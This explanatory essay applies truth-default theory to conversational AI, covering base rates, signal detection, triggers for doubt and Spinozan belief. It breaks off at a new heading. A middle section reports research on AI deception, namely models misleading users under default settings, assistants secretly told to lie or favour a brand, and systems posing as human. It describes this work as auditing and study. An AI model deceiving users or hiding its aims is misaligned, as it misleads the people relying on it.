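# Why people believe conversational AI: the truth-default, deception by machines, and what restores suspicion

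## What the truth-default is and how it is measured

The American communication scholar Timothy Levine developed truth-default theory to explain why people believe what others tell them. The theory starts from the observation that listeners mostly accept a message without considering whether it might be deceptive, which Levine calls the truth-default state. People leave this state when an event or a piece of information, called a trigger, makes them consider deception. Levine published the theory in a 2014 article in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology* and then at book length in *Duped* (2019).

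The evidence for the theory comes from people listening to other people. Conversational agents, AI systems that people talk with in ordinary language by text or voice, are a newer kind of speaker. They can be fluent but wrong, and a company or an experimenter can give them aims the user doesn't know about. Levine's essay *Automated Trust* (2026), which opens with students using references that an AI had made up, extends the theory to AI. Experiments can test whether the extension holds, but their results need careful reading because several similar-looking numbers measure quite different things.

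### From a bias to a default

The theory grew out of a narrower idea, truth bias, which is the tendency to judge messages honest more often than not, whether or not they are. Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks, who had studied dating couples, named it in 1986. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine measures it as the proportion of judged messages that people judge honest. Anything above one half is truth bias, and Levine's own research has always found a proportion above that.

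As a graduate student, Levine worked with McCornack on whether a warning could undo the damage truth bias does to accuracy. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) recalls their 1990 finding that a warning about possible deception reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine says he first attributed truth bias to flawed or lazy thinking but later came to see it as sensible. Most people are honest most of the time, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so someone who simply believes others will usually be right. He had meant to call the theory "Truth Bias Theory" but changed "bias" to "default", partly because "bias" sounds negative.

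In *When to believe lies*, Levine also makes a practical argument by asking readers to imagine a society in which nobody could presume honesty. People there would have to assess every piece of information they received, and they would get bogged down.

Truth bias and the truth-default state are easy to confuse. Truth bias is the tendency, when asked whether a speaker is honest, to say yes more often than no. In the truth-default state, a person makes no such judgement because deception never comes to mind. In the same essay, Levine remarks that most readers will not have wondered whether he really wrote *Duped* until they reach the sentence that raises the possibility. Most will still believe him after considering it, so they will have moved from the default to a considered belief with the same content.

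What people say about others' honesty is a poor guide to whether they believe what they hear. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a 2025 study, participants estimated what percentage of people would lie to them in any given interaction. The average answer was about 37%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. The study also found no evidence of a link between how trusting people were and how they judged statements.

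### What people think when nobody mentions lying

The truth-default is hard to measure because asking participants whether a speaker is lying prompts them to think about lying. Researchers therefore cannot observe the default in an ordinary lie-detection experiment. They can instead ask questions that don't mention honesty and see whether participants bring it up themselves.

In 2020 Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore studied the truth-default with online video. Each participant watched one of six clips chosen to vary in credibility, including educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an over-the-top satire of one. Participants then wrote down what had gone through their minds (a thought-listing task), and the researchers ran automated searches of the answers for words related to deception. Apart from the satire, the clips produced little sign of disbelief.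 This was true even of the political speeches, although people often say that politicians lie. Levine and colleagues concluded that extreme implausibility usually overcomes the default, but not always.

A word search misses doubts that people felt but did not write down, and doubts expressed in unexpected words, such as a sarcastic "sure". A bored viewer may also list no doubts without believing the clip. However, the search did pick up disbelief in responses to the satire clip, where it was common. The low counts for the other clips therefore probably reflect a real scarcity of doubt, though they can't show exactly how rare it was.

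David Clare applied the approach to the standard lie-detection experiment. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, built on his finding a year earlier that people in such experiments seldom judge honesty unless the experimenter prompts them. Since people do judge honesty in ordinary life, he asked what leads them to do so, and proposed that one cause might be a personal stake in the outcome. Clare (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, again reported that people seldom assessed honesty unprompted. If people in these experiments rarely consider honesty unless asked, the field's well-known accuracy figures describe performance on a task that researchers created by asking.

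Levine's favourite evidence is closer to everyday life. Psychologists often use confederates, research assistants who pose as fellow participants. The deception is face to face and can last a whole session, yet real participants almost never suspect it. Levine puts their accuracy at detecting it near zero. This is an experienced researcher's observation, not a count from a controlled study. Participants also have little reason to be suspicious, but that is the condition the theory describes.

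Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* that the public is likely more vulnerable to deception than lie-detection experiments suggest, because those experiments prompt people to consider whether they are being told the truth or a lie.

### How well people judge when someone asks

Most of the numbers in the field come from prompted judgements. In a typical experiment, reported in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* (Schindler and Reinhard, 2015), 156 German participants watched 24 video messages in which students described films. Some students gave their real opinion, while others pretended to dislike a film they liked or to like one they disliked. After each video, participants had to classify the message as true or as a lie. They called 53.4% of the messages true, a small but statistically reliable truth bias.

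Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 studies in a 2006 meta-analysis, and their averages are the field's reference point. As Schindler and Reinhard report them, people without special training judged 54% of messages correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. This gap is called the veracity effect, and it results from truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest. If people call 61% of truths and 53% of lies honest, then with equal numbers of each they call 57% of all messages honest, which is the figure Bond and DePaulo found. Leaning towards "honest" makes a judge more accurate on truths and less accurate on lies, even if the judge has no skill at telling them apart.

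Schindler and Reinhard cite studies in which prisoners and police officers showed a lie bias, the opposite of the usual truth bias. They explain the difference by the consequences of each kind of mistake. A police officer may think it much worse to believe a liar than to suspect an honest person, while someone who wrongly accuses a friend of lying may lose the friend.

### Why the share of honest messages matters

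An overall accuracy of 54% sounds like a fact about human ability. It is partly a fact about the experiment, because it depends on the base rate, the share of messages in a setting that are honest or deceptive. Hee Sun Park came up with the idea behind the veracity effect as a master's student, and in 2001 Park and Levine turned it into a formula, the Park-Levine probability model:

accuracy = (share honest × accuracy on truths) + (share deceptive × accuracy on lies)

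With Bond and DePaulo's figures and an even split, this gives 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%. If 90% of the messages are honest, which is closer to ordinary conversation, the same judges score 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% = 59.6% without being any better at telling lies from truths. Levine stresses that the relationship is linear, so each extra percentage point of honest messages raises accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, a hundredth of the 14-point gap between the two accuracies. An accuracy figure therefore holds only for the base rate of honest messages at which it was measured.

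The formula also applies to a listener who never judges at all. Someone in the truth-default state accepts every message, and so scores 100% on truths and 0% on lies. If 90% of messages are honest, that listener is right 90% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the average judge. On these figures, believing everything is more accurate than judging when more than about 55% of messages are honest. This result is the core of Levine's quantitative argument that the default is adaptive. But the listener who believes everything also falls for every lie, and the formula measures only average accuracy, so it gives a ruinous lie the same weight as a trivial one.

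Suppose a warning makes a judge more suspicious, and the judge now recognises 57% of lies, ten points more than the average judge, and 51% of truths, ten points fewer. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Listener | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Overall, 50% honest | Overall, 90% honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
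| Average judge (Bond and DePaulo) | 61% | 47% | 54% | 59.6% |
| Warned judge (illustration) | 51% | 57% | 54% | 51.6% |

The warning doesn't change overall accuracy when half the messages are honest, but it lowers accuracy by eight points when 90% are honest, because the judge doubts many more true messages and catches only a few more lies. A researcher who tested the warning only on lies would still report a ten-point improvement. Studies of warnings about AI can go wrong in the same way if they test people only on false or manipulative output.

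The example shows the same direction of effect as real findings but exaggerates its size. Levine summarises the research as showing that suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies, and that the two changes average out. In his account, suspicion shrinks the veracity effect without reversing it, but the judge in the example does better on lies than on truths, as a police officer with a lie bias might.

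### Separating discernment from suspicion

Signal detection theory separates two things that a percentage of correct answers combines. For any yes-or-no judgement, d′ ("d-prime") measures discernment, the ability to tell honest messages from deceptive ones, and c measures response bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the message.

Treat a lie as the signal that the judge is trying to detect. A hit is then a lie that the judge calls a lie, and a false alarm is a truth that the judge calls a lie. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and rates below 50% become negative. Then:

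d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of zero means the judge calls truths and lies deceptive equally often, and so can't tell them apart. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to say "lie", and a negative c means the judge says it readily.

Bond and DePaulo's average judge has a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39% (the truths that the judge fails to recognise). The z values are −0.075 and −0.279, which gives a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about +0.18. For the warned judge of the illustration the hit rate is 57% and the false-alarm rate 49%, with z values of 0.176 and −0.025. That gives a d′ of about 0.20 again and a c of about −0.08. The warning has moved the judge from a mild leaning towards "honest" to a slight leaning towards "lie", and has left the ability to tell the two apart where it was. (Averages over hundreds of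 studies make these values rough, but the comparison does not depend on the second decimal.)

By contrast, a judge who got 70% of truths and 70% of lies right would have a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of zero, and would score 70% at every base rate. An intervention that helped people tell good advice from bad would move them in that direction.

A shift in c can still be useful. If lies are common in some setting, or if believing a lie does far more harm than doubting a truth, a more suspicious listener will do better without being any more skilled at telling lies from truths. But the shift can't reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Listeners can also shift toward belief. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who see a speaker being questioned believe the speaker more, although their accuracy does not improve.

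Some researchers dispute that suspicion leaves discernment unchanged. In two experiments in 2020, Mariëlle Stel and colleagues induced distrust in some participants and trust in others. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, defend the finding that distrust made people less accurate at judging both lies and truths, partly because distrustful people relied more on false beliefs about how liars behave. In signal detection terms, distrust would then lower d′. Levine doubts this. Distrustful participants in those experiments rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in the first and 2.09 in the second, whereas people in the wider literature do slightly better than chance. He argues that the cues they relied on, such as averted eyes and blinking, carry almost no information in either direction, so using them should reduce accuracy to chance but not below it.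 He suspects that the speakers were unusual. Hundreds of earlier results support his position, and his explanation seems likelier. Still, Stel's team found the effect twice, so it would be premature to assume that making people suspicious never harms their discernment.

### What counts as deception by an AI

All of this research concerns human liars, and a lie is usually defined by the speaker's intent. Markowitz and colleagues write that a false statement is not a lie if the sender lacks deceptive intent. A politician who makes a false claim but believes it is mistaken, not lying. This definition is hard to apply to a conversational agent, because people disagree about whether such a system intends anything, and a transcript would not settle the question.

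One response is to leave intent out of the definition of deception. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, treats conversational deception as material misrepresentation, meaning that the system conveys something unreliable when checked against facts the auditors fixed in advance. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures how far a dialogue misaligns the listener's beliefs. Under default settings, with no instruction to deceive, the models it tested averaged 0.41. In a housing task, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.52.

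Both definitions suit an audit, which examines what a system does to its users. They are less useful for studying why people believe, because they don't distinguish an honest mistake from a planted falsehood. Intent is easier to identify in an experiment, because the experimenter knows the system's instructions and can attribute the intent to the person who wrote them, without looking for it inside the machine.

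On that basis, an AI deceives when it makes a false claim under instruction, as when a shop tells its assistant to say that a cheaper product is out of stock when it isn't. It also deceives when it pursues a hidden objective, one that its user isn't told about and that may conflict with the user's interests. An assistant secretly told to favour one brand can do this while saying only true things. Finally, an AI deceives when it takes on a false identity, for example by passing itself off as human. Confederates in psychology experiments deceive people in the same way, and almost nobody detects them.

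Unintended error falls outside the definition. When a chatbot invents a reference, the reader ends up with a false belief, but the falsehood serves no aim that anyone gave the system. Open persuasion is also excluded. A charity's chatbot that says at the start that it is asking for a donation does not conceal its purpose, however hard it pushes, though any figures it makes up about the charity's work are still deceptive. The default deception in the 2025 paper is harder to classify. No one told the models to mislead, but they had tasks to carry out, and the paper reports the most deception in a charity task, where persuasion may have looked like helpfulness. Falsehoods that serve an assigned task are probably closer to deception than to error, even if no one ordered them.

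In 2021, the media scholar Simone Natale proposed a broader term, "banal deception". Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, explain it as deception that requires no motive or plan from the machine. It occurs when a technology presents false or misleading content in a setting that plays to its users' mental shortcuts, which designers can arrange on purpose. Zhan and colleagues connect this to the truth-default state, which people leave only when something seems "fishy". They also surveyed 220 ChatGPT users, all of whom had reported deceptive answers before taking part. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (42%). Most people would call those shortcomings, and neither requires an intent to mislead. The term is still useful for describing the user's position, because someone who is not considering falsehood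 will accept an invented reference and a planted lie in the same way. The cause does matter for working out what might reveal the falsehood and who is responsible for it.

Much of the experimental work on deceptive AI studies persuasion with a concealed aim and involves little lying in the strict sense. These studies typically measure belief shift (the change in a person's rating of a claim from before to after a conversation) and compliance (the share of decisions in which a person chooses what the AI steered them towards). Neither measures whether people detect deception, because a participant may follow a steering assistant because its arguments were good, or may suspect an agenda and agree anyway. Researchers can ask participants directly about suspicion, but if every participant met an AI with a hidden objective, the answers give a hit rate without the false-alarm rate that is also needed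 to calculate d′. The experiment needs to include an honest assistant as well to test whether people can tell the two apart.

What makes deception realistic also differs between people and machines. Levine's laboratory, on the website of the National Communication Association, gives three conditions for good research material: the researchers know the truth for certain, the speakers decide for themselves whether to lie, and it matters to them whether others believe them. A person who lies on a researcher's orders doesn't meet the second condition, which makes the deception less realistic. But orders from whoever runs an AI product are one of the ordinary ways it comes to deceive people, so an experiment that instructs a model to mislead can be quite realistic. The third condition has no clear equivalent for a machine, since it's doubtful that anything is at stake for it.

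## What makes people start to doubt, and what a machine does not give away

According to truth-default theory, a strong enough trigger brings a listener out of the truth-default state. The listener becomes suspicious, looks for evidence, and then either judges the message deceptive or goes back to believing it.

Levine laid out these steps in his 2014 article, where he named five kinds of trigger for doubt: an apparent motive to lie, behaviour that looks dishonest, contradictions within the message, a conflict between the message and what the listener knows, and a warning from a third party. He doesn't present the list as complete. In *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, Targow (2020) attached the article to a Californian murder appeal, arguing that the trial judge had made it harder for jurors to doubt a key witness.

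A trigger has to cross one threshold to make the listener suspicious, and the evidence has to cross another before the listener concludes that the message is a lie. Levine presumes that suspicion has the lower threshold, so people can wonder about a message without reaching a verdict. He also expects suspicion to be temporary. Someone who never finds enough evidence of a lie eventually goes back to believing by default, while someone who finds evidence in the speaker's favour actively judges the speaker to be honest. On this account, a chatbot user who wonders about an answer but doesn't check it will probably end up believing it.

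Levine gives no measure of a trigger's strength apart from its effect, which is the scheme's weak point. If a warning leaves people as trusting as before, a defender of the theory can always reply that the warning was too weak. The claim that people need some trigger is easier to test. Levine reports that in Clare's experiments, fewer than 5% of participants mentioned honesty or deception when nobody had raised the subject, although some of the messages they heard were implausible.

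### How people discover real lies

Participants in lie-detection experiments usually have to judge a stranger on the spot from a short recording. In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues instead asked college students how they had discovered a lie in their own lives. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, report that most of these lies had come to light through other people, physical evidence, the student's own knowledge or a confession, and seldom through the liar's behaviour. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students discovered most of the lies hours, weeks or months later. Masip and Sánchez pooled four studies of this kind and found that 82% of the indicators people mentioned were non-behavioural and 17% behavioural, though a later study of theirs did not find this difference.

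People may be more likely to remember dramatic discoveries of lies. Sánchez and colleagues reduced this problem by asking 25 students, over ten weeks, to fill in a survey every time they thought they had caught a lie. The students reported 67 lies. They had discovered 61% of them without suspecting anything beforehand, and had detected only 43% within ten minutes of hearing them. Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a man whose girlfriend says she will be studying all weekend, and who later sees a picture of her dancing at a party. He goes from believing her to being nearly certain that she lied, with no period of suspicion, so a single piece of evidence can apparently be enough to cross both thresholds at once.

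When the students did suspect something first, they often watched the speaker's behaviour, but this rarely settled the matter. Of the 27 strategies they called useful, 16 sought outside information and seven relied on behaviour. Among the other 13, the figures were three and seven. The sample is small, and the survey covers only lies the students believed they had caught, so it can't show how many they missed or how often they accused an honest person. Knowing they had to report lies may also have made them more watchful.

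Novotny, Carr and colleagues argue in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* that nonverbal clues can arouse suspicion, which then leads people to look for hard evidence. This fits truth-default theory, which treats a dishonest-looking manner as a trigger for suspicion but a poor basis for judging whether someone is lying. It also suggests that when a speaker has no nervous manner to notice, the listener may never start looking for evidence.

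### Levine's extension of the theory to AI

In *Automated Trust*, Levine discusses the students with their invented references alongside recent experiments in which researchers used AI to detect deception. He argues that most information is accurate enough, and that fact-checking is the best way to assess the rest. But fact-checking depends on doubt, and people in the truth-default state see no reason to check. Levine applies this reasoning both to what AI tells people and to automated fact-checking.

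The 2026 essay changes the theory's subject from honesty to whether information is true. Levine's 2014 article defines a message as honest if it has no deceptive purpose, intent or awareness behind it, even if it is inaccurate, so a reference that a chatbot invents by accident counts as honest. An unsuspecting reader will accept both lies and errors, so it is reasonable to extend the truth-default to both. The triggers for suspicion are harder to extend, because a motive to lie doesn't indicate an honest mistake. A user who reasons that a chatbot has nothing to gain by lying may wrongly feel safe from its errors too.

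The argument that believing is usually right also depends on how often answers are accurate, which differs between systems and between topics. The evidence for the five triggers comes from human speakers, so their implications for conversational agents are only predictions for now.

### A reason to lie

Levine's projected motive model starts from the observation that people lie for a reason and that others know this. Levine reports that in three experiments in 2010, he, Kim and Blair found that people almost always believed confessions but doubted denials more often. Someone who denies wrongdoing has something to gain from being believed, while a false confession usually doesn't benefit the speaker.

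A motive to lie also changes how people read a statement. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* (2020), Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues gave 300 German-speaking participants, nearly all students, a woman's account of sexual harassment by a coworker. The researchers wrote three versions using criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), a method that scores statements for features typical of real memories, such as unusual details, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps. Some participants first read that the coworker had been promoted instead of her and that the two had argued shortly before the alleged incident. Others read that she had no such grievance, or read nothing about motives. The table shows the share of each group that judged the account true.

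| Information about motive | Rich account | Medium account | Sparse account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 88% | 84% |
| No reason to lie | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| A reason to lie | 88% | 59% | 52% |

Participants who had read nothing about motives believed the sparse account as readily as the rich one, even though they rated the sparse account's content lower. Those who knew of a reason to lie were much more critical, but only of the two weaker accounts. The researchers had invented the case, so the experiment can't show whether the critical participants were more accurate, but it does support Levine's claim that people seldom use what they notice about a message until something makes them suspicious.

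Knowing a speaker's incentives can make people very accurate. Sánchez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bond and colleagues in which people who only saw the speakers judged 51% of them correctly, while people who only knew the speakers' incentives judged 97% correctly. Surprisingly, people who had both kinds of information scored 76%, so seeing the speaker made them worse at using what they knew. The incentives must have predicted lying almost perfectly in that experiment, which they would seldom do elsewhere.

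A conversational agent has no obvious self-interest, such as a promotion to win or a quarrel with the user. The company that runs it may have much to gain from a sale or a longer conversation, but users will only see a motive if they think about the company while reading the answer. The theory predicts that most won't, and that telling them about the company's interest would make them more critical. Experiments with secretly instructed assistants test whether users work this out for themselves. The harassment study suggests that even telling them might not be enough, since people who knew of a motive still believed the rich account. A language model can easily add convincing details, corrections and admissions of uncertainty to any statement.

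### Nervousness and fluency

People around the world expect liars to avoid eye contact, shift about and seem nervous, but most of these signs don't help detect lies. *I Told You So!*, a study of such beliefs, cites a meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues that examined 158 possible cues to deception. Nearly three quarters had no relation to lying, and most of the rest had only a weak one.

Levine thinks people respond less to single cues than to a speaker's whole manner, or demeanour. He gives confidence, friendliness and extroversion as examples in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022). According to his 2014 article, eleven behaviours and impressions together make a person seem honest. Across eight experiments, how honest people seemed strongly predicted whether they were believed but had little to do with whether they were telling the truth.

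Levine calls a speaker "matched" if the impression they give fits the facts, as when an honest person seems honest or a liar seems shifty. Smooth liars and awkward honest people are "mismatched", and nearly everyone misjudges them. Levine cites research finding that people may wrongly see autistic adults as deceptive. He adds that he has no visual memory, so he can't honestly give visual details of events he witnessed. An interviewer who took detail as a sign of honesty would misjudge him.

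Levine attributes the small advantage over chance in lie-detection experiments to a minority of people who lie so badly that almost anyone can tell, while the rest are practically unreadable. This explanation is more speculative than the findings on demeanour. A chatbot that writes in the same manner whether its statement is true or false would give people no badly told lies to catch. People who judged by manner alone would then have a d′ of zero. A confident, friendly manner would also push their response bias towards belief, although the chatbot would be a matched speaker only when it was right.

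Fluency can hide errors, and *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), a framework for studying AI hallucinations (false statements that an AI generates), suggests that an authoritative style may also lead people to trust a text or read it superficially. This is plausible, but the article proposes it as a subject for research and doesn't test it.

A voice agent's speech can contain pauses, hesitations and changes of pitch that text leaves out, but these come from its training and design, and there is no reason to assume that they become more frequent when a statement is false. An awkward synthetic voice could even make people doubt accurate information, just as an awkward manner makes them doubt honest people. In the experiment by Bond and colleagues, watching the speaker distracted people from better information. A user reading text has no face to watch, which might be an advantage, but only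 if the user already has the better information.

### Contradictions and known facts

Levine says the content of a message can arouse doubt through poor coherence, when its parts contradict one another, or poor correspondence, when it conflicts with outside evidence or what the listener already knows. Levine considers correspondence more useful, since a careful liar can tell a consistent story. In eight experiments by Blair and colleagues, which Sánchez and colleagues summarise, people were right 57% of the time when they could see only the speaker's behaviour and 75% of the time when they also had background knowledge about the situation.

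The Californian appeal depended on this kind of knowledge. The defence could not make its opening statement until the prosecution had presented its case, so jurors heard the witness deny knowing any of the perpetrators before they learned that the defence had evidence that she did. Targow argued that without this context they had no basis for doubting her answers while she was on the stand. Targow was applying the theory as an advocate, not testing it, but many chatbot users are in a similar position because they get an answer before they know anything that might count against it.

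People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, such as whether two medicines are safe together, so they can't check the answer against their own knowledge. Everyday lies often concern people the listener knows, and evidence that exposes the lies keeps turning up by accident. People are unlikely to come across such evidence about a wrong answer on medicines. Still, many of a chatbot's claims are easier to check than a friend's account of the weekend. A student can look up a reference in a library catalogue in a minute, but the theory predicts that the student won't, because nothing about the reference looks wrong.

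Contradictions are also hard to notice if they are spread over several conversations, or if the chatbot tells different people different things. A written transcript makes them easier to find, but the user needs a reason to reread it. *I Told You So!* reports that human liars contradict themselves more than truth-tellers do, but a language model can contradict itself without any deceptive instructions. An inconsistency should therefore make a user doubt the answer, but it is weak evidence that anyone meant to mislead them. These are predictions based on how the trigger works in human conversation, and they would be straightforward to test.

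Once suspicious, people can ask questions, and their accuracy depends heavily on which ones they ask. Levine reports that experts who were free to question possible cheaters reached more than 90% accuracy. In *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023), 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans, and their accuracy ranged from around 30%, well below chance, to as much as 65%, depending on how the Americans were questioned. Good questions bring out statements that the listener can check, or lead the speaker to confess. A user can question a chatbot for as long as they like, but may get only more fluent statements from the same source. A confession is weak evidence if the system agrees with whatever the user accuses it of, and a system instructed to keep its aims secret may deny them. Outside evidence should therefore matter even more with a machine than with a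 person.

### Warnings from a third party

If a conversational agent shows no motive to deceive, no nerves and no obvious mistakes, truth-default theory implies that a warning from someone else is the most likely trigger for suspicion. Teachers, for example, can give this warning, and *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) recommends covering hallucinations in AI literacy courses.

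The classic experiments on forewarning concern human liars. In 1990 McCornack and Levine studied 107 unmarried couples for *When lovers become leery*. They found that under certain conditions, arousing people's suspicion substantially improved how well they detected a partner's deception. How suspicious people generally were also affected their accuracy. Levine recalls that truth bias persisted even in the high-suspicion condition, where most of the time people considered deception and believed their partner anyway.

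McCornack and Levine proposed that a moderate amount of suspicion would help more than too little or too much. In 2011 Rachel Kim and Levine compared this idea with a simpler one, that suspicion makes people better at judging lies and worse at judging truths. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 people, who then judged videotaped interviews in which speakers denied cheating. The results fitted the simpler idea better, and Levine cites them to support his view that the gains and losses average out.

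In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020), Stel, Schwarz and colleagues review several experiments in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy, and one in which it made experts, but not novices, less accurate. They suggest that some studies found no effect because their scores combined truths and lies, which would hide a gain in accuracy on one and a loss on the other. A warning can therefore change many individual judgements without changing the overall score.

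### Whether distrust makes people worse judges

The opposing-effects account implies that suspicion changes people's response bias (how readily they judge others to be lying) but not their discernment (how well they tell lies from truths). Stel and colleagues dispute that this holds for distrust. In their terms, a suspicious person is unsure of someone's motives and looks for information, while a distrustful person already expects bad motives. They suspected that distrust makes people deliberate more and therefore rely on their mistaken beliefs about how liars behave.

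To induce distrust without mentioning it, researchers asked some participants to squint while watching videos. To induce trust, they asked others to open their eyes wide. In a pilot with 24 people, squinting lowered ratings of how trustworthy strangers looked in photographs from 4.64 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, 93 students watched eight interviews with people who all denied stealing money, though some had stolen it. Wide-eyed participants rated the liars as more deceitful than the truth-tellers (4.22 against 3.27), while squinting participants rated the truth-tellers as more deceitful than the liars (4.15 against 3.27).

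In the second experiment, 54 students each watched one of four silent clips. A control group received no instructions about their eyes. Squinting participants again rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 5.31 to 3.19, while the other two groups rated them almost equally. Squinting participants who watched a truth-teller also mentioned more false signs of lying when they explained their judgements, which statistically accounted for only part of the effect.

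Levine objects that useless cues should lead only to guessing. Stel and van Dijk reply that one of the false beliefs points the wrong way. People think that liars move their hands more, but liars tend to move them less, and 27.8% of participants mentioned hand movements. They also argue that findings about suspicion don't settle what distrust does. Both sides cite a 2005 study by Levine and colleagues. Levine takes it to show that training people to look for the wrong cues doesn't push accuracy below chance, while Stel and van Dijk cite it as a case in which accuracy fell below chance.

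Levine's other explanation, that the speakers were unusual, can't be the whole reason. Small sets of speakers do produce erratic results, because a few mismatched people can skew the average. But the squinting and wide-eyed participants in the first experiment came to opposite conclusions after watching the same eight speakers.

A more basic problem is that squinting may not have made participants in the first experiment distrustful. They were no readier overall to judge people deceitful than wide-eyed participants were (average ratings of 3.71 and 3.75). Stel and colleagues take this as a sign that distrust changes how people think and doesn't simply make them cynical, but it could equally mean that squinting didn't induce distrust. The second experiment did find a general rise in suspicion, but it had only about nine people for each combination of instruction and speaker type. Settling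 the dispute would take a larger experiment with many more speakers and a more direct way of inducing distrust. Until then, the opposing-effects account is the better guide to what suspicion does. Its direct support comes from only a few studies, but even Stel and colleagues, reviewing the mixed evidence, conclude that the pattern often holds.

Even if Stel and colleagues are right, the harm may not apply to chatbots. In their explanation, distrust misleads people by making them rely on false beliefs about eyes, hands and posture, none of which are present in a text conversation. The harm would apply if people held equally mistaken beliefs about writing, for instance that a polished or overly polite answer signals manipulation. A distrustful user might then reject a chatbot's accurate answers because of their style.

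## Competing explanations of belief and what they predict for machines

Rivals to Levine's truth-default theory disagree with it about what happens between hearing a claim and believing it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert sees belief as even more automatic than Levine does. Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account and the theory of epistemic vigilance credit listeners with more judgment. These accounts also predict different things about chatbots, such as whether people would believe a chatbot less if they knew how often it was wrong or whose interests it served.

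### Whether understanding a claim means accepting it

René Descartes thought that people can understand an idea before deciding whether it is true. Baruch Spinoza thought that people accept every idea as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two kinds of mind to libraries. Descartes's librarian reads each new book and tags fiction red and non-fiction blue, so an unread book has no tag and nobody mistakes it for either. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work but makes an unread novel look like non-fiction.

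Both explanations predict the same beliefs once a person has finished assessing a statement, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people partway. They told 35 students that they would be learning Hopi words, and showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was made up. The word "true" or "false" followed most sentences. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. In a later test, the interruption made little difference to true sentences, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false sentences the figure dropped from 55% to 35%, and students mistook more of them for true (33% instead of 21%). A habit of guessing "true" doesn't explain this well, because when students wrongly thought they recognised a new sentence, they called it false more often than true.

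A second experiment is relevant to whether warnings work. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned, just before or just after each face appeared, whether the man's happiness was real. Interruption cut correct identification of the fake smiles from 65% to 35%, and learning the truth beforehand gave no protection. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people can't choose to start from disbelief. That is a lot to conclude from 18 usable participants, each of whom saw only one fake smile that came with both an advance label and an interruption.

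In a third experiment, people who had quickly read a false sentence were more likely to judge it true when they saw it again. A follow-up, *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), moved from invented words to more serious judgements. People read false information about a criminal defendant, some while distracted by a second task. The distracted readers believed the information and used it when deciding the defendant's sentence.

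Some philosophers take the idea further. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people believe what they hear even when the speaker has told them it is false. *Belief*, another defence of the Spinozan view, cites evidence that people later reason from information they accepted while distracted, which would mean that their acceptance is more than a memory error.

Later experiments count against the strong version. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found the expected bias towards "true" when people had to choose between true and false. When people could also say they were undecided, they behaved as Descartes would have predicted. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. People mistook falsehoods for truths more often than the reverse when the claims were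 plausible, but less often when they were implausible. Ford and Nadarevic (2025) describe the reversal in the team's 2022 publication as only a trend, so the safer conclusion is that the Spinozan pattern depends on plausibility, rather than that implausible claims reverse it.

The most careful test concerns memory. In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) object that older studies only counted correct answers, which mixes up remembering a claim, remembering whether it was true, and guessing. They showed 208 German speakers 60 claims about invented brands, most with a badge marking the claim as true or false, and used a statistical model to separate the three processes. If people tag only falsehoods, they should remember a "false" badge better than a "true" one. In the group that saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the badge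 was 62% for true claims and 66% for false ones. In the group that saw mostly false claims, it was 61% for true claims and 57% for false ones. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

Nobody interrupted those participants, so the study is better evidence of what people store than of what happens in the first second after reading. Still, the claim that nobody can understand a sentence without believing it now looks too strong. More plausibly, distracted people often fail to register that something was false, though guessing may explain part of that as well. Levine's 2014 article proposes a default similar to Gilbert's, but his theory requires only that people seldom think about deception.

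### Street's adaptive lie detector

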